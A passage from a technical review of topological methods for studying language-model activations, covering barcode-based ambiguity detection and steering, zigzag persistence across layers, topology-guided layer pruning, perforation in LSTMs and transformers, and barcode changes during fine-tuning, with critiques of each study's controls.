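The barcode statistics' advantage over the neurons is small and varies between models. The neurons did better on AmbigQA in Llama 3.3 70B and both Ministral models. On CLAMBER, prompting did better than the barcode statistics in both Gemma models. Limiting the neuron classifier to seven neurons gives both classifiers the same number of inputs, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a more demanding comparison with a linear probe on the full activation.

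Loops made no difference on AmbigQA and added about three percentage points on CLAMBER. The rest of the performance came from the spacing of the tokens, which may partly reflect the length of the question. A clear version of an ambiguous question will often be longer because it adds the missing details, and a question with more tokens has more H0 bars. If the bars are equal in length, the five longest make up half the total when there are ten bars but only a third when there are fifteen.

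Two results fit this explanation. On AmbigQA, the barcode classifier scored between 78.0 and 79.3 per cent in all eight models, as one would expect if it relied on a property of the text, while the neuron classifier ranged from 66.5 to 83.6 per cent. On CLAMBER, the barcode classifier recognised every question in the category that contains worked examples, but only 27 to 33 per cent of clear questions. The worked examples probably make the prompts in that category unusually long. A classifier based on length alone would test this explanation directly.

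Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of their statistics can separate clear questions from ambiguous ones. The proof assumes that the possible meanings of an ambiguous question form separate groups or a loop, and that the distances between token activations closely match this arrangement. It gives no evidence that such an arrangement exists in a language model.

### Steering without changing the barcode

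To steer a model, Jiang and colleagues collected two groups of training questions, those it had answered directly despite a problem and those for which it had acknowledged the problem. For each new question, they found the 5, 20 or 50 questions in each group whose barcode statistics were most similar to those of the new question. They averaged the activations of each set, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to every token's activation at the chosen layer, including the tokens the model generated.

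For example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked when India conducted its nuclear test at Pokhran. Before steering, it gave a date in 1974. After steering, it pointed out that there had been several tests and asked which one the user meant.

The researchers tested this on questions to which the original model had given unacceptable answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses after steering.

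| Model and data set | Barcode-selected examples | Seven-neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLAMBER | 57.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, AmbigQA | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, CLAMBER | 36.4% | 23.5% |

The intervention changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the topology of the tokens affects that behaviour. Adding the same vector to every token moves the whole cloud without changing any distance within it, so the barcode at that layer is the same before and after steering, even though the response is different. The intervention gives causal evidence about the added vector, which is an ordinary difference between average activations.

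Barcodes affect the result only through the choice of training questions. The comparison with the seven-neuron method doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because that method not only used all the suitable training questions but also calculated its direction differently and changed only seven coordinates. A better control would keep the rest of the barcode method and choose the same number of questions at random, or choose those with the most similar average activations. The results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for Qwen on AmbigQA.

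The model should have asked for clarification on every test question, so a model that always asked could score highly. Jiang and colleagues don't report how steering affected the model's answers to clear questions.

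## Tracking topology across layers and fine-tuning

Fay and colleagues computed a separate barcode for each layer, so they could compare how many loops two layers have but not tell whether a loop in one layer is the same as a loop in the next. A bar records only the distances at which a loop appears and disappears. Two layers can therefore have identical bars for loops that run through different prompts, and a loop that survives from one layer to the next can have a different bar if the points spread out.

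Yoon, Ghrist and Giusti (2022) explain in *Persistent Extensions and Analogous Bars* that matching bars between two data sets requires extra information about how the data sets are related. Even within one barcode, a bar doesn't always correspond to a particular loop. If two bars cover the same thresholds, the path around both loops is a third loop, and any two of the three can represent the two bars.

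In a language model, the extra information is available because the same prompts pass through every layer, so each point in one layer's cloud corresponds to a known point in the next layer's cloud.

### How zigzag persistence works

Ordinary persistent homology can follow a loop because the complex only grows as the threshold rises. Between two layers, some pairs of prompts become neighbours and others stop being neighbours, so neither complex contains the other. *Zigzag Persistence* (Carlsson and de Silva, 2008) solves this problem by allowing a sequence of complexes to shrink as well as grow.

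Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied the method to the layers of language models:

1. At each layer, join every prompt's activation to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Fill in every group of points whose members are all joined. Call the result for layer ℓ the complex K_ℓ.
3. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert their intersection, which contains only the points, edges and triangles that both layers have.
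4. Follow each loop through the resulting sequence.

The intersection fits inside both layers, so the sequence is

K₁ ⊇ K₁∩K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂∩K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

A loop continues from one layer to the next if the intersection contains a version of it that is a loop in both layers. Otherwise its bar ends. Any unmatched loop in the next layer starts a new bar. (*Applications of Zigzag Persistence to Topological Data Analysis* (2011) gives a similar rule for unions, matching two loops if they become the same loop when the complexes are combined.) A theorem guarantees that the sequence splits into bars in exactly one way.

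These bars span the model's layers instead of a range of distances. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose k in advance, whereas ordinary persistent homology covers every threshold.

### Five points over three layers

Suppose the activations of five prompts, A to E, lie in a plane. In every layer, four of them are the corners of a square with side 1, and the fifth lies 1 unit straight out from the middle of one side.

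- **Layer 1:** the square is ABCD, and E is outside side AB.
- **Layer 2:** the square is still ABCD, but E is now outside side CD.
- **Layer 3:** the square is ABED, and C is outside side AB.

With k = 2, each corner joins the two adjacent corners. The fifth point joins its two closest corners, each 1.12 away, and forms a filled triangle with them.

| Complex | Edges | Filled triangle | Betti numbers |
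|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | AB, BC, CD, DA, AE, BE | ABE | (1,1,0) |
| Layers 1 and 2 | AB, BC, CD, DA | none | (2,1,0) |
| Layer 2 | AB, BC, CD, DA, CE, DE | CDE | (1,1,0) |
| Layers 2 and 3 | AB, BC, DA, DE | none | (1,0,0) |
| Layer 3 | AB, BE, DE, DA, AC, BC | ABC | (1,1,0) |

The three clouds have the same shape and size, so their ordinary barcodes are identical. The zigzag barcode has two H1 bars. The first runs from layer 1 to layer 2, because the intersection of those layers still contains the square ABCD. The edges that layers 2 and 3 share form an open path from C to E, so the first loop ends there and the loop in layer 3 is new. (E is a separate piece in the first intersection, although it is connected in both layers. This extra piece is a by-product of the method.)

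If C lay outside side BE in layer 3 instead, layers 2 and 3 would share the closed path formed by edges AB, BC, CE, DE and DA. Triangle CDE makes this path equivalent to ABCD in layer 2, and triangle BCE makes it equivalent to ABED in layer 3, so a single bar would run through all three layers. A bar can therefore represent the same loop across layers even when the points on it change. The square in layer 3 is the same in both versions, so whether it counts as a new loop depends only on the position of C.

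### Phases of depth

Gardinazzi and colleagues compared several models and data sets and described four phases across the layers. Their follow-up, *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), covers Llama 3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4 on a collection of movie reviews. It measures the rate at which new pieces or loops appear at each layer (births' relative frequency) and how long they survive (inter-layer persistence). In the example above, the loop in layer 1 survives into layer 2 but not into layer 3.

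All three models changed rapidly in the early layers, had a stable arrangement in the middle and reorganised before the output. This confirms that newer models also have a stable middle region, at least on one data set. The number of phases is still unclear, since three describe these models and four described the earlier ones.

The stable region is limited evidence about topology, because if each layer adds little to the residual stream, most prompts keep the same neighbours and any loop survives, including one that arose by chance. A useful null model would start from a random point cloud and move each point as far as the corresponding real activation moves at each layer. Measuring the share of nearest neighbours that stay the same between layers would also help, and it doesn't require homology. If that share showed the same phases, tracking loops would add little information.

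### Choosing layers to remove

Layer pruning makes a model smaller and faster by removing whole layers. If the arrangement of prompts hardly changes over several layers, those layers may be expendable, so Gardinazzi and colleagues removed consecutive layers with high inter-layer persistence.

In the 2024 study, Gardinazzi and colleagues obtained scores comparable to those of existing pruning methods, which was almost inevitable because their criterion selected nearly the same blocks of layers. In the follow-up, pruning in high-persistence regions maintained performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. OSS-20B was more sensitive to pruning but showed the same trend. The measure can therefore find removable layers, but so can simpler measures of similarity between layers.

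*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage in models that process images or video as well as text. Its points are the tokens of one input instead of the last tokens of many prompts. The paper compares its method with eight others on LLaVA-NeXT (at a pruning ratio of 50 per cent) and VideoLLaMA2 (at 60 per cent). The table gives the average performance of some of the pruned models as a percentage of the full model's. Each recalculated figure is the average of the benchmark scores after dividing each one by the full model's score.

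| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, reported | LLaVA-NeXT, recalculated | VideoLLaMA2, reported | VideoLLaMA2, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag persistence | 91.6 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| TAMP | 90.9 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| LLM-Streamline | 87.4 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 94.6 |
| Wanda | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

Some of the reported averages don't match the benchmark scores behind them, though the topological method ranks first either way. LLM-Streamline, which removes layers based on how similar their activations are, did much better on VideoLLaMA2 than its reported average implies.

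Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. On LLaVA-NeXT, uniform pruning kept 86.0 per cent of performance, scoring layers by their topology raised this to 87.5, and tracking loops across layers raised it to 89.8. The full method reached 91.6. However, the average time to process an input rose from 54.8 milliseconds with uniform pruning to 60.3 with the full method. The topological calculation takes place before the model is used, so it shouldn't slow the pruned model down. The full method may instead have kept more of the model, since the extra 5.5 milliseconds are about 5 per cent of the unpruned model's 105.4.

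Zheng and colleagues give a layer a high score if the loops and pieces that first appear there last for many layers, and they remove the layers with high scores. This pruning rule is puzzling, because a layer where lasting structure first appears seems worth keeping. In the five-point example, layer 2 is the natural candidate for removal because its loop already existed in layer 1, but no loop first appears there for the rule to score.

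### Counting holes in transformers and recurrent networks

Barcodes can also be compared across architectures and over the course of training. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, did both, treating the tokens of each sentence as one point cloud. They summarised its holes in a single number, which they call perforation:

φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

Here H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ is the number of cavities, and so on, and the logarithms are of successive primes. A circle has perforation log 2, or 0.69. A torus has 2 log 2 + log 3 = log 12, or 2.48. Because 12 factors into primes in only one way, 2 × 2 × 3, φ determines the number of holes in each dimension.

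Fitz and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state. At each stage of training, they computed the perforation of 2,000 sentences. In English, German and Japanese, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens, while that of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero. Most of the change happened in the first 20 passes through the training data.

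Fitz and colleagues measured perforation in transformers using saved versions of two small Pythia models from 100 points in training. It dropped sharply at the start and then stayed below about 2. They also trained a convolutional network, in which each layer combines only nearby tokens. Perforation settled at 3 to 6 in its middle layers and stayed near zero in its input and output layers. They suggest that transformers have few holes because their layers are fully connected.

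Two controls used meaningless text with the same sentence lengths as real text. One kept the natural frequencies of words, and the other made every word equally likely. Perforation stayed near zero in LSTMs trained on either kind of text. Pythia's perforation fell during training on both, much as it did on English, although it started higher when every word was equally likely.

Fitz and colleagues conclude that the holes distinguish real from artificial language in recurrent networks but not in transformers. But the two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the LSTMs were trained on the artificial text, while Pythia was trained on real text and only tested on the artificial text. Testing an English-trained LSTM on artificial sentences would make the comparison fairer. The researchers also prepared shuffled English sentences, a stricter control because each sentence keeps its words, but their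 plots cover only the real and artificial text.

The larger problem is that some of the counted holes may be noise. A perforation of 15 corresponds to about 22 loops in one sentence, if there are no cavities. Fitz and colleagues set no minimum length for the bars they count, and random points produce many short ones. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* reports about 238 loops in a structureless Gaussian cloud of 160 points, the size of its subsamples. Perforation may therefore have risen in the LSTMs because their hidden states spread out in more directions and formed more loops by chance. Naitzat and colleagues knew the true shapes when they tracked the falling Betti numbers in their classifiers, but nobody knows the true shape of a sentence. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as each sentence's activations would show how many loops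 to expect by chance.

### An early peak during fine-tuning

The same study, by Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, also follows changes during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a purpose. They fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, and the other three were base models. They trained each model separately on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of the two.

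The researchers saved each model every five steps at the start of training and less often afterwards. They ran the same prompts through every saved version and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the H1 barcode had moved since the previous version. This distance combines the shifts of all the matched bars, whereas the bottleneck distance takes only the largest shift.

In all four models, this movement rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came at about step 15 to 20 in Gemma and step 5 to 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. To test whether the change was concentrated early, the researchers calculated the share of the total movement that fell in the first third of the steps:

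C = (movement in the first third) / (total movement).

They then shuffled the order of the saved versions 2,000 times and recalculated C each time. The real order gave a significantly higher value in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma trained on helpful answers, with p = 0.12. The early peak also appeared again when they repeated the runs for the three base models with different random seeds.

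This is good evidence that the activations change most at the start of fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence that particular loops form or disappear then, because the Wasserstein distance compares barcodes that were computed separately. In the five-point example, the distance between any two layers would be zero, even though the loop in layer 3 is new.

### What H1 adds to simpler measures

Malhotra and colleagues measured three simpler quantities on the same clouds: the movement of the centroid (the average activation), the change in total variance, and the change in mean distance between points. All three had the same early peak, so detecting it doesn't require topology. In Gemma, however, the movement of the centroid and the change in variance fell back to their lowest level by about step 35, while the H1 barcode kept changing. Phi-3 behaved similarly.

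The researchers conclude that H1 detects a continuing reorganisation that the other measures miss. But the activations could keep moving without a change of shape. If 250 activations each move a distance m in random directions, the movements largely cancel and the centroid moves only about m/√250, or 0.06m. Shifts can't cancel in the Wasserstein distance because it adds up the squared shifts of hundreds of bars, most of them probably noise. The average distance that each prompt's activation moves would be a better comparison. It is easy to calculate because the prompts are the same at every step, and it would also detect movements that cancel in the centroid.

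### Differences between objectives and models

During the early peak, the three kinds of training data were indistinguishable. With three random seeds for each, the p-values for a difference were 0.998 in TinyLlama, 0.92 in Gemma and 0.93 in Mistral. By the end of training, the barcodes differed, and some H1 statistics in Gemma were one to two standard deviations apart. All three kinds of data moved the barcode statistics in similar directions, and harmless answers usually moved them furthest.

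The evidence for these later differences is weaker than the evidence for the early peak because it comes from one run for each kind of data. Two runs on the same data with different seeds might also produce different results. The researchers drew 64 subsamples from each cloud, but they rightly do not treat these as independent runs.

The direction of change also depended on the model. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the H0 bars in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3. This entropy is higher when the points are more evenly spaced, so the base models' activations became slightly less evenly spaced, while Phi-3's became more evenly spaced. For a subsample of 160 points, the entropy can't exceed ln 159, or 5.07. The Gaussian cloud had almost exactly this value, and the fine-tuned models came close to it.

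Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3's earlier instruction training. This is plausible, but Phi-3 is the only instruction-tuned model in the study and also differs from the others in its architecture and original training data. Fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would separate these explanations.

They also compared the barcodes with behaviour. The base models refused only about 2 to 3 per cent of harmful requests even as their barcodes changed, while Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 per cent. A more sensitive measure, the change in predicted next-token probabilities, showed that the base models' outputs were changing too. The barcode's movement peaked one saved version, or five steps, before this measure in five of nine runs and at the same time in the other four. This is the smallest lead the study could detect, so it is weak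 evidence that internal changes come first.

### Linking a tracked hole to a meaning

Most of these results locate a change at a certain layer or training step without explaining what changed. The clearest link between a tracked hole and a meaning comes from Gardinazzi and colleagues, who follow a loop of month tokens from layer 5 to layer 14. The zigzag barcode shows that it is the same loop throughout, which separate barcodes for each layer could not show.

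Even this example doesn't show which components create the loop or whether the model uses it. The model may also still have the information after the bar ends. Attention may have moved it to another token, as in the month questions that Feucht and colleagues studied, and a zigzag barcode of one token position can't detect it there.

Pruning intervenes on the model, but it removes all of a layer's functions at once. If performance stays the same, the layer was not essential, but the result gives no evidence about any particular loop that passed through it.

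Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, propose a way to connect holes with behaviour during training. They build complexes from a model's performance on a set of tests chosen in advance, instead of from its activations. They use zigzag persistence to track how the relations between these abilities change as the model learns, forgets and relearns them, and work through a small constructed example. They do not assume every hole corresponds to an ability. They would call a change in homology a candidate for a new ability only if it survived robustness tests and comparison with null models, and separate behavioural tests supported it.

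Researchers could apply a similar standard to the loop of months by disabling individual attention heads and neurons in the layers just before it appears. If disabling one of them prevented the loop from forming and made the model worse at questions about the order of the months, but not at unrelated questions, this would suggest that the component helps form the loop and that the model uses the loop to answer those questions about order.
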